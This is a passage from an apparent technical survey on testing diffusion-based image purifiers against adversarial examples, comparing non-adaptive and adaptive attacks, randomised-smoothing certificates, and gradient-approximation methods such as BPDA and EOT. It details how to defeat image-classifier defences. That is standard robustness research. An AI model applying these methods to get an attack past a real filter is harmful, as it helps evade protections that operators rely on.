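Using AutoAttack also adds less here than it would against a robust classifier. Its standard code runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the classifier still gets right. Unless the tester changes this, the 220 images that the ResNet-50 misclassified before any attack reach the purifier unaltered. Most of the others probably come from APGD-CE, the first attack in the sequence, because it usually fools an undefended network. The test therefore mainly shows how well the purifier works against one version of PGD.

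The test also can't measure what an attacker could do with access to the purifier. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack through DiffPure itself, with the same budget and noise level and also on a ResNet-50, and measured a robust accuracy of 40.93%.

### Plain PGD against eight purifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on more purifiers. They computed PGD examples from 500 NIPS contest images on a bare ResNet-50 at 4/255, and passed them through eight purifiers. Three are simple: a mean filter over 5 by 5 neighbourhoods, JPEG compression at a quality setting of 20%, and a Gaussian purifier, which adds faint noise and then blurs the image. The other five use diffusion models, and include DiffPure and SSNI, which adjusts the amount of noise for each image.

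Wang, Zheng and colleagues count every misclassified attacked image as a success for the attack. The table shows the attack's success rate beside each pipeline's error rate on unaltered images.

| Purifier | Wrong on clean images | Wrong under PGD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 11.0% | 32.8% | 21.8 |
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 18.4 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 17.2 |
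| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 8.8 |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 4.0 |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 1.6 |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 1.2 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 0.4 |
| Average of the eight | 7.3% | 16.5% | 9.2 |

An attack success rate of 6.0% against DiffPure means that the pipeline misclassified 30 of the 500 attacked images. It misclassified 24 without the attack. If the two counts were independent, they would typically differ by about seven by chance alone, so these figures give no clear sign that PGD had any effect on DiffPure. For SSNI, the count rose from 11 without the attack to 31 with it, which is too large a difference to put down to chance. PGD therefore clearly had some effect on SSNI, even though the two purifiers look equally robust in the middle column.

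Subtracting the clean errors is only a rough correction, because the two groups of errors may involve different images. The attack may have caused as few as six new errors, if DiffPure failed again on all 24 images it had misclassified when clean, or as many as 30, if it classified all 24 correctly under attack. The attack's success rate on the 476 images DiffPure classified correctly when clean could therefore be anywhere from 1.3% to 6.3%. Results for each image would give the exact rate.

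Wang, Zheng and colleagues meant to select only images that every system classified correctly, so there should have been no errors on clean images. But the systems using the mean filter and JPEG made some, and randomness can't explain them because both purifiers are deterministic. Most likely, the team selected the images using the classifier without a purifier, which classified all 500 clean images correctly.

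Separately, the published average is too high. Wang, Zheng and colleagues write that the purifiers reduce PGD's success rate to 25.7% on average, but according to a note to their table, that average includes the undefended classifier, on which PGD succeeded every time. Without it, the mean for the eight purifiers is about 16.5%, of which 7.3 points are clean errors. PGD therefore adds about 9 points, roughly a third of the published figure. The error weakens their own argument that the purifiers give real protection against ordinary attacks.

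Their results for targeted PGD at 16/255 have the same flaw to a greater degree. The published average success rate is 13.3%, but it falls to 2.4% when the undefended classifier is left out. Targeted tests have the advantage that clean errors hardly affect this figure, because a pipeline that mislabels a clean image will seldom assign it the attacker's class.

Even a correct average hides large differences between the purifiers. PGD added less than two points to the error rates of DiffPure, ContrastDiff and DCDefense, but more than 17 points to those of MimicDiffusion and the two blurring filters. A purifier that uses a diffusion model can evidently do badly even when the attacker has ignored it.

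When a purifier removes nearly all of a non-adaptive attack, its robust accuracy depends mainly on how well it handles clean images, as Hoang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 illustrate. Their purifier searches near the input, within a limit called the purification radius, for an image that a diffusion-type model can reconstruct well after noise is added. They attacked the classifier alone with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

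| Purification radius (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, non-adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% |

A developer who used this non-adaptive test to choose the radius would pick 2, because the smallest radius does the least damage. But Hoang and colleagues found the reverse order under an attack that takes the purifier into account. A radius of 2 was the weakest setting, with 48.17% robust accuracy, compared with 69.08% at 3.

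### The NIPS contest of 2017

The largest test of this kind was the 2017 NIPS contest, which Kurakin and colleagues organised to speed up research on attacks and defences. It had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes the attacks as "non-interactive black-box", meaning that a team submitted a program and received no output from the defences it attacked. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the organisers set the perturbation budget, each attack produced one adversarial example per image, and every example then went through every defence.

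The contest had an advantage over the tests described above because other people supplied the attacks and had an incentive to make them work. A developer who tests their own purifier also chooses the attack, and may unintentionally choose a weak one. Liao and colleagues' denoiser faced 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks and came first of 107 teams with a score of 0.953. The next four teams scored between 0.911 and 0.924.

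The attackers still had to guess which defences they would face, and the best of them guessed well. The winning untargeted attack ran ten steps of a momentum-based method on eight networks at once, four of them ordinary classifiers and four adversarially trained. It therefore accounted for one common type of defence, adversarial training, but not for denoisers.

The winning defence used four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and averaged their class scores. Two of the four had been adversarially trained. Its score of 0.953 reflects the combined effect of denoising, adversarial training and averaging, so one cannot tell from it how much the denoisers contributed.

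Judging by their names, three of the four classifiers in the winning defence were versions of networks that the winning attack had used as surrogates: a ResNet-152, an adversarially trained Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. Teams on both sides started from the same public models. The attack on this defence may therefore have been closer to the "same classifier" row of the table than the term "black-box" implies.

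The organisers' secrecy was also incomplete. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that its Inception-ResNet-v2 model served as a baseline defence, and that its developers released the model publicly after the first round. Any team could then attack it with full access to its gradients.

Scoring by average accuracy also meant that rare failures barely lowered a defence's score, which is why the winner could come first despite its 11.8% accuracy against one attack. If a defence averages 95.8% over 155 attacks, adding one more attack that cuts its accuracy to 11.8% lowers the average by only about half a point, but a real attacker would use that attack.

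Liao and colleagues had trained their denoisers for the contest on 14 kinds of attack, all at 16/255 and most of them iterative attacks on several networks. The contest therefore tested how well a defence trained on one set of attacks coped with similar ones from other teams. The result is useful, but it gives little evidence of how the denoisers would fare against an attacker who studies them first.

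### When the test is worth running

The most practical argument for a non-adaptive test is that it needs far less computation. At the 17.14 seconds per image that Nie and colleagues measured for DiffPure, purifying 1,024 adversarial examples takes about 4.9 hours on one processor. An attack of 100 steps through DiffPure that averages the gradient over 20 random runs at each step needs 2,000 purifications per image. At the same speed, those take about 9.5 hours, not counting the time to compute gradients. This is why researchers often run adaptive attacks on only a few hundred images.

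For some purifiers, there is no straightforward alternative to testing with examples made without the purifier. JPEG's rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't follow it. Purifiers that work in many steps have usable gradients in principle, but ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step and may run out of memory. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list 20 purifiers and mark two as non-differentiable, nine as prone to running out of memory and two more as possibly so. According to Nie and colleagues, earlier developers facing this problem either used only black-box attacks or approximated the gradients. A hard-to-compute gradient is a reason to start with a simpler test, but it does not make the purifier safer.

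The third argument is that many real attackers will not know about the purifier. Liao and colleagues say that white-box attacks are less likely against practical systems, so defences against black-box attacks are more valuable. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply in effect that secrecy offers little protection, because a company may keep its exact defence private while the general method and a similar trained model are public. Whether attackers will know about the purifier depends on the application. Attackers may never study a filter that protects an obscure service from adversarial images already in circulation, but the operator of a well-known content filter should expect them to study it.

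The owner of a picture has to choose the protective perturbation before publishing it, and can't see or control what other people do with the file afterwards. A test in which the perturbation takes no account of the purifier is therefore close to the real situation for the image protection that Zhao, Zhai and colleagues study. It is less realistic for the classification attacks in their appendix, where an attacker can design the perturbation with the purifier in mind.

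Non-adaptive tests are useful alongside adaptive ones. If a purifier fails on examples made without it, a researcher does not need to run a more elaborate attack. If an attack through the purifier succeeds less often than one that ignored it, the adaptive attack probably has a fault, such as misleading gradients or too few steps. A researcher can also save the non-adaptive examples once and test any number of purifiers on exactly the same images.

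### What a report of the test should state

A reader can interpret the robust accuracy from a non-adaptive test only if the report also gives the following.

- **The surrogate.** This means the exact network and weights, and whether they are the same as the target's. The same images can be strong examples for one target and weak ones for another. When Liao and colleagues tried their "white-box" set on an undefended ResNet, it got 63.3% of the images right at 4/255, compared with 14.5% for Inception-v3.
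- **The budget and the attack.** The report should give the norm, the scale of the colour values and the number of steps. If it used AutoAttack, it should say which of the four attacks produced the examples that went to the purifier.
- **The undefended baseline.** This is the accuracy of the target's classifier on the same adversarial examples without the purifier. If it is well above zero, part of the robust accuracy comes from examples that never worked.
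- **The clean errors.** The report should measure these through the whole pipeline, on the same images as the attack, and ideally say which images changed from right to wrong. Results from different image sets are hard to compare. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' test, DiffPure kept 95.2% of the images that the bare ResNet-50 had classified correctly. In Zhao, Zhai and colleagues' test it can have kept at most 82%, since the bare classifier got 804 images right and the pipeline only 659.
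- **The random draws.** For a purifier that makes random choices, the report should say how many times it purified each image and how it combined the results.

Random draws affect the meaning of the result as well as its precision. Suppose a pipeline gets 90% of adversarial examples right when it purifies each one once. It may always succeed on 90% of the images and always fail on the rest, or it may succeed on every image with a probability of 90%. A tester can't tell which from a single run. In the second case, an attacker who can submit the same image ten times will get at least one wrong answer about 65% of the time, whereas in the first case resubmitting an image achieves nothing. Purifying each image ten times and taking a majority vote would also give very different results in the two cases.

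Repeated runs also show how much of a difference between papers is noise. Nie and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 67.79% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, with a margin of 0.43 points. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues measured 64.4% at the same noise level and give no margin. With 1,024 images, the standard error from the choice of images alone is about 1.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 3.4-point gap. The two groups probably differed in some detail of the set-up, such as the ResNet-50's weights or how they resized the images. The gap is larger than the 2.4 points by which EditorClean beat DiffPure in robust accuracy.

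## Why an attack that ignores the defence overstates its robustness

A non-adaptive test can overstate a purifier's robustness but, except by chance, cannot understate it.

1. The worst perturbation within the budget decides whether a pipeline is robust on an image.
2. Any attack may miss that perturbation, so the accuracy it leaves is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.
3. An attacker who knows about the purifier can still use the non-adaptive example, and can also search for a better one.

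Let R be the true robust accuracy and R_N the accuracy under the non-adaptive attack. Let R_NA be the accuracy when an image counts as robust only if it survives both the non-adaptive attack and an adaptive one. Then

R ≤ R_NA ≤ R_N.

If the purifier makes random choices, the attacker compares perturbations by how often they cause an error over many runs, and the same inequalities hold for the average error rates.

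The inequalities don't show how large the overstatement is. If a purifier removed every perturbation, all three numbers would be equal. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between the true and measured risk a model's "obscurity" to the attack. When obscurity is high, the model has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. They measured it for the guided denoiser by Liao and colleagues. With perturbations of up to 2/255 on ImageNet, the pipeline classified 75% of images correctly when the attack ignored the denoiser and 0% when PGD ran through it.

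Giving the attack more computation doesn't correct this overestimate. A longer search on the bare classifier gets closer to the worst perturbation for that classifier, but that perturbation may be harmless to the purifier and classifier together. Uesato and colleagues point out that a model with no real robustness can score anything from zero to its clean accuracy on transferred examples, depending on how similar the surrogate is to the model.

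### A two-pixel example

Take a classifier for images with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which computes the score

3x₁ − x₂ − 0.98

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image (0.5, 0.5) is a cat with a score of 0.02. The purifier replaces both pixels by their mean, which leaves this image unchanged. The budget is 4/255, or about 0.0157.

An attacker who ignores the purifier lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the full budget, because x₁ has a positive weight and x₂ a negative one. The score falls by 4ε to −0.043, and the classifier alone labels the image "dog". But the two changes cancel in the mean, so the purifier restores the original image exactly.

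An attacker who takes the purifier into account starts from the score of the whole pipeline. Both pixels become (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the score is

3(x₁ + x₂)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 0.98 = x₁ + x₂ − 0.98.

Both weights are now positive, so the attacker lowers both pixels. The mean falls by ε, the score falls by 2ε, and the pipeline classifies the image as "dog".

| Perturbation | Score without purifier | Score with purifier |
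|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Non-adaptive, (−ε, +ε) | −0.043 | 0.020 |
| Adaptive, (−ε, −ε) | −0.011 | −0.011 |

The adaptive example also fools the bare classifier. PGD on the bare classifier would never produce it, because the other perturbation lowers that classifier's score twice as much. In the earlier formula for transfer, the signs of the two gradients agree on exactly half of the pipeline's gradient, so the transferred step makes no progress against the pipeline.

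The purifier helps a little, raising the budget an attacker needs to change the answer on this image from about 1.3/255 to about 2.6/255. At 2/255, the pipeline is therefore robust, but the bare classifier isn't. A non-adaptive test can't measure that improvement because its examples fail at every budget. It would give the pipeline the same perfect score at 4/255, where an attacker can change the answer, as at 2/255.

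An inadequate evaluation doesn't prove that a defence is worthless. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) develops attacks on thirteen published defences to judge whether their original evaluations were adequate. It acknowledges that some of the defence techniques may improve robustness, but says that only a strong adaptive evaluation could show this.

### When the adaptive search fails

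An adaptive attack can do worse than a non-adaptive one if its search goes wrong, usually because of gradient masking. An attacker who keeps the non-adaptive examples as a fallback will do at least as well as the non-adaptive attack.

Suppose the purifier in the example rounds each pixel to the nearest hundredth instead of averaging. As with JPEG's rounding, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD with full access to the purifier has no direction to follow and fails. The non-adaptive attack, which ignores the purifier, still succeeds. Its example is about (0.484, 0.516), which the purifier rounds to (0.48, 0.52). This scores −0.06, so the pipeline answers "dog".

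In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found this reversal in trained networks. They tested two ImageNet classifiers trained on single-step adversarial examples. The attack takes one gradient step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, with a budget of 16/256. The table gives the error rates.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
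|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| One step, target's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred from an Inception-v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| Random half-budget step, then one step with the target's own gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |

The white-box step does much more damage than the transferred one against the ordinary network, as expected. But against both adversarially trained networks, the error rate is almost ten percentage points higher with the transferred step. Anyone who tested only with the networks' own gradients would have concluded that the attack hardly worked.

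Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the training. A network can lower its loss on single-step examples by becoming robust, or by making its loss curve so sharply around each image that a single step misses the adversarial examples that remain. In support of this, they found that a single step reached about 19% of the highest loss they could find on the ordinary Inception-v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The trained network's gradients were larger on average, so the step was weaker because of their direction.

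The table's last row confirms the diagnosis. A random step moves the image out of the sharply curved region to a point where the gradient is far more useful. With this step added, the white-box attack on the trained Inception-v3 reaches 64.8%, compared with 40.8% for the strongest of 20 transferred attacks. Full access therefore does help the attacker, but the original attack made poor use of it.

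These classifiers had no purifiers, and PGD already starts with a random step, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how PGD performs against a purifier. But gradient masking was common in early defences generally. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that claimed white-box security without a proof, all from one conference, and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking.

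### Transfer as a check on masking

A transfer attack doesn't use the defended model's gradients, so masking them can't stop it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends one even to researchers with full access to a defence. The surrogate should be as similar to the defended model as possible, and the undefended classifier is a good starting point. The white-box attack should succeed more often than the transfer attack. If it doesn't, the researcher should examine the images on which only the transfer attack succeeded and find out why the white-box attack failed.

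In the two-pixel example with rounding, this check would reveal at once that the zero gradient was misleading.

Attacks that query the pipeline without using gradients offer a similar check. SPSA, for example, estimates which way to move by trying random changes in opposite directions and comparing the scores. Uesato and colleagues ran it at 8/255 against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained adversarially with PGD. The classifier's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD, as expected if the gradients are sound. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes black-box attacks as unaffected by gradient masking, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks often fail on models with random components. Many purifiers add random noise, so a failed SPSA attack on one of them is weak evidence.

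Raising the budget is another way to check the attack. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a pipeline still appears accurate at that budget, the attack is faulty.

These checks can reveal masking, but none can rule it out. Suppose the two-pixel purifier averages the pixels and rounds the result to the nearest hundredth. The non-adaptive example fails because its changes cancel, and PGD through the purifier fails because rounding makes the gradient zero, so both tests would show perfect robustness. Yet lowering both pixels by 4/255 gives a mean of about 0.484, which rounds to 0.48 and scores −0.02. An attacker can find this example by using the gradient of the averaging step alone, which is the idea behind BPDA.

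In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating five common signs of gradient masking as a complete test. Some defences that rely on masked gradients show none of these signs, and Popovic and colleagues are particularly concerned with defences that inject random noise.

Since no single attack is reliable, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise counting as AutoAttack does, so that an image is robust only if it survives every attack:

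robust accuracy = average over images of (minimum over attacks of c),

where c is 1 if the pipeline's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an adaptive attack fools a pipeline on 40 of 100 images, and a non-adaptive attack fools it on 20, including 5 that the adaptive attack missed. The separate accuracies are 60% and 80%, but the combined figure is 55%, and this is the tightest upper bound that the two attacks provide.

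If the organisers of the NIPS contest had ranked defences by their worst result, the winning denoiser would have placed below another entry, which altered images at random before classifying them. The denoiser's accuracy fell to 11.8% under one attack. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the other entry kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every attack.

Running many attacks doesn't make a test adaptive. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity partly to the 2019 advice, because AutoAttack combines different attacks and needs no tuning. But Carlini, Athalye and colleagues also say that standard attacks with default settings are not enough, since the designers of those attacks tuned them on earlier defences. If a tester runs AutoAttack on the bare classifier and purifies the results afterwards, none of its four attacks accounts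 for the purification.

### Attackers who don't know about the purifier

The argument so far assumes the attacker knows there is a purifier. If real attackers seldom do, the non-adaptive result is the one that matters. Liao and colleagues take a similar view when they prefer defences against black-box attacks.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, replied that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". When they ran ordinary PGD through both the denoiser and the classifier at 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%.

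- Carlini and Wagner had introduced this attacker as an extremely weak one, to show that some defences failed even against it. They never meant it as a standard for success.
- Many earlier defences already withstood such attacks, so another one that does so adds little.
- A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get round it.
- Even a black-box attacker may know that there is a defence and how it works, and lack only its exact parameters.

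The following year, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues went further and wrote that there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They report that Carlini and Wagner regret not making their purpose clear and don't want researchers to cite their paper to justify such tests.

This is based on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a small secret, such as a key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues add that the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker who can query the system must not be able to work it out.

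The fresh random noise that DiffPure adds on each run is hard for an attacker to discover and easy for the operator to replace. By contrast, an attacker might discover that a purifier is in use by submitting images and observing which changes have no effect, and the operator can't easily change that once it is known. A trained purifier's weights fall between these cases. They are harder to discover than the purifier's existence, but a large diffusion model is expensive to retrain, and many purifiers use public models.

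There is still a reasonable case for secrecy in deployed systems. Tramèr and colleagues prefer security against white-box attacks, but call black-box security a reasonable and more tractable goal for models in use. Uesato and colleagues, who broke the guided denoiser, still consider the denoiser real progress against black-box attacks. An operator can also limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones. Someone who wants to get a few images past a content filter may give up well before a determined researcher.

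This argument supports keeping a purifier's details secret more than it supports testing with attacks that ignore the purifier, because an attacker without the exact weights can still develop an attack on a similar purifier. Developers who rely on secret weights should test against that kind of attacker.

Secrecy is also irrelevant to some reasons for studying robustness. Researchers may want to know how a classifier behaves at its worst even if nobody will ever attack it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search might find it. To find the worst case, the search has to use everything known about the system.

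### Certificates

Testing more attacks can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound because it proves that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the classifier's answer, including ones nobody has thought of.

The main method for certifying robustness on large images is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) added a specially trained denoiser in front, which made it possible to certify existing classifiers without retraining them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced that denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model, so the system closely resembles DiffPure with a vote at the end.

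1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of the image.
2. Remove the noise with one pass through the diffusion model, and classify the result.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh noise and count the answers.
4. Use the counts to find a probability p such that, with high confidence, one noisy copy receives the winning label with probability at least p.

If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

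r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof uses the same picture as the earlier calculation for DiffPure, with two clouds of noisy images whose centres are as far apart as the original and attacked images. If that distance, s, is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, so most noisy copies are ones that the original image could also have produced. In the worst case for the defender, the winning label's probability falls from p to

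Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

which stays above one half as long as s is less than r. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, r is about 0.58, and a perturbation of size 0.5 can lower the probability to no less than about 63%. Nothing in this argument depends on how the denoiser or classifier works, so gradient masking can't affect it.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues ran the certification on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. Their classifier is 88.6% accurate without noise. The table gives the share of images that the system classified correctly with a proof covering the stated ℓ2 distance.

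| Noise σ | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At σ = 0.25, which is close to DiffPure's usual noise on ImageNet, the true robust accuracy on these images for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lies between 71.1% and 82.8%, subject to the small error rate of the sampling. The upper limit is the clean accuracy, which an attack can't raise. This is a narrow range to obtain without running any attacks.

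The zeros reflect a limit of the proof rather than successful attacks. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.9993. This limits r to about 3.2σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25. At a distance of 1.0, the proof therefore cannot certify any image, though the system may still be robust on many of them. More noise extends the proof to larger distances but lowers accuracy, because the diffusion model has less of the original image to work from.

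Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues also found that a diffusion model run normally, over many steps with fresh noise, tends to invent realistic details that turn the object into something else. A single pass gives a blurrier image that the classifier recognises more often. On CIFAR-10, a multi-step method without fresh noise did better still, raising a Wide-ResNet's accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) focuses on a related weakness, that denoised images still differ from those the classifier learned from. Further training on denoised images reduces the problem. In the 2022 experiments, it raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%.

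The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to a pipeline that purifies each image once, as DiffPure does. In use, the system can also decline to answer when the vote is too close. Certification is also slow. At the published speed of 1.5 seconds per image, 10,000 runs take more than four hours on one processor. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that all such proofs cover only the images tested, not new ones.

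The most serious limit for purifiers is that the guarantee covers only small changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on a 224 by 224 image allows an ℓ2 change of up to 6.09, about twice the largest distance in the table. Even the 13.1% of images certified at an ℓ2 distance of 3.0 are guaranteed safe only up to an ℓ∞ budget of about 2/255. Researchers therefore still need attacks to measure how a purifier performs at 4/255, and the result depends on how well those attacks search through the purifier.

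## How adaptive attacks on purifiers are computed and what they found

An attacker who wants to run PGD against a purifier needs the gradient of the whole pipeline f(g(x)). The chain rule splits this gradient into two factors:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_zL(f(z), y), with z = g(x).

The second factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the purified image z. The first is the Jacobian J of the purifier, a table of how fast each colour value of the output changes with each colour value of the input. For a 224 by 224 image, J would have about 23 billion entries, so software computes the product one operation at a time without ever writing J out. Most of the difficulty in attacking purifiers comes from J. Rounding makes it zero, random choices change it from run to run, and when the purifier is a diffusion model, computing the product in the ordinary way runs out of memory.

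### BPDA

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces a missing or useless Jacobian with that of a similar but smoother function. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In the simplest version, the attacker relies on the fact that a purifier should return almost the same image it received. If g(x) ≈ x, then J is roughly the identity, and

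∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_zL(f(z), y), at z = g(x).

At each step, the attacker purifies the current image with the real purifier, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the unpurified image. The attacker uses the smooth replacement for the purifier only in the backward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also used it in the forward pass, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another. Because each BPDA step is slightly inaccurate, the attack often needs more steps than it would with exact gradients.

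In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the identity approximates the purifier well enough for the attack to work if the purifier only rounds. BPDA uses the classifier's gradient, (3, −1), so it lowers x₁ and raises x₂, and it reaches an adversarial example at 4/255. If the purifier averages the two pixels before rounding, the same attack fails however long it runs, because the two changes cancel in the average.

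The attack succeeds if the attacker keeps the averaging step in the backward pass and approximates only the rounding. BPDA that replaces the whole purifier with the identity can therefore fail on any purifier that mixes pixels strongly, so an attacker should approximate as little of the purifier as possible.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* criticises the developers' tests of ME-Net, a purifier that hides random pixels and fills them in by matrix estimation. The developers replaced the whole purifier with the identity in the backward pass, although the hiding step is differentiable and only the matrix estimation needed replacing. They also did not average over the random choice of pixels.

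### EOT

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If the purifier makes random choices, the attacker wants to raise the average loss over those choices. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker runs the purifier k times at each step and uses

(1/k) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(gᵢ(x)), y),

where gᵢ is the purifier with its i-th set of random choices.

Suppose the true average gradient for one colour value is 1, and a single run estimates it with a random error whose standard deviation is 5. One run gives the correct sign about 58% of the time, the average of 20 runs about 81%, and the average of 100 runs about 98%. PGD uses only the sign, so averaging 20 runs helps a great deal, but each step then takes 20 times as much computation.

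Attackers often combine the two methods. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which introduced a purifier based on an energy model, tested it with

(1/H) · Σ ∇_{zₕ} L((1/H) · Σ f(zₕ), y),

where z₁ to z_H are H purified versions of the same image. This attack averages the classifier's scores first and computes one loss from the average, which suits a defence that also averages its scores over many runs. The gradient stops at the purified images, as in BPDA with the identity.

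EOT fails if k is too small for the amount of noise. It also can't repair a bad approximation of J, because averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. For example, with the purifier that averages two pixels, a thousand runs of BPDA with the identity would all give the same useless direction.

### The breaks of 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used these methods to attack defences that had been described as secure against attackers with full access. Guo and colleagues proposed five image transformations: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and smoothly restoring them, and rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs. Xie and colleagues resized the image at random and padded it with zeros at a random position. PixelDefend used an autoregressive model to find a more probable image nearby.

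Athalye and Carlini later did the same for Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser. The table compares accuracy under attack before and after these re-evaluations.

| Defence | Images and budget | Earlier result | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations | ImageNet, small ℓ2 budget | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 8/255 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
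| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 4/255 | 75.2% | 0% |

EOT was enough to attack cropping, and BPDA with the identity was enough for JPEG and the reduction in colour levels. Restoring deleted pixels and rebuilding from patches are both random and non-differentiable, so attacking them required both methods. The ℓ2 budget for these attacks is uncertain because *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives the average change per colour value as 0.005 (about 1.3/255) in one place and 0.05 (about 12.8/255) in another. The smaller value is more likely, since the paper also gives the change as 1% of the image's magnitude.

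Tests of random resizing show how an adaptive attack can still be too weak. Xie and colleagues had attacked their own defence using a small, fixed set of patterns, each a combination of size and position. The resulting examples worked for those patterns but often failed on others. There are about 12,500 possible patterns, and they considered an attack on many more of them computationally impossible. EOT doesn't need to try them all because it draws a few new patterns at every step. It succeeded on every image, even when success required the classifier to be wrong in all ten runs.

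Attacking the guided denoiser required neither method, because it is an ordinary neural network without randomness. Attacking Pixel Deflection, a purifier by Prakash and colleagues that swaps random pixels, required BPDA for the swapping step. Athalye and Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0% at 4/255 as well. When they chose the wrong label in advance, the attack succeeded on 97% of images, counting only those that received that label in at least nine runs out of ten.

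BPDA only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one its generator can produce. On handwritten digits, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual defence searches imperfectly for the closest output and often changed these examples to different images. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images. The search errors made the defence harder to attack, but they are a poor basis for security because a better search would remove the protection.

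### Why diffusion purifiers are harder to attack

DiffPure's many denoising steps, each with one call to a large neural network, cause three problems for an attacker.

The first is memory, because ordinary backpropagation has to store every step. On a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, Lee and Kim could backpropagate through at most 20 denoising steps for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, whereas DiffPure uses 100 for CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet.

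The number of steps also affects the gradient itself, because the Jacobian of the whole process is the product of the Jacobians of its steps. Over 150 steps, shrinking the gradient by 5% per step would leave less than a two-thousandth of it, while enlarging it by 5% per step would make it about 1,500 times as large. PGD doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradient, so uniform shrinking would do no harm until the numbers became too small for the computer to represent. Uneven shrinking is worse because it changes which parts of the image dominate the gradient.

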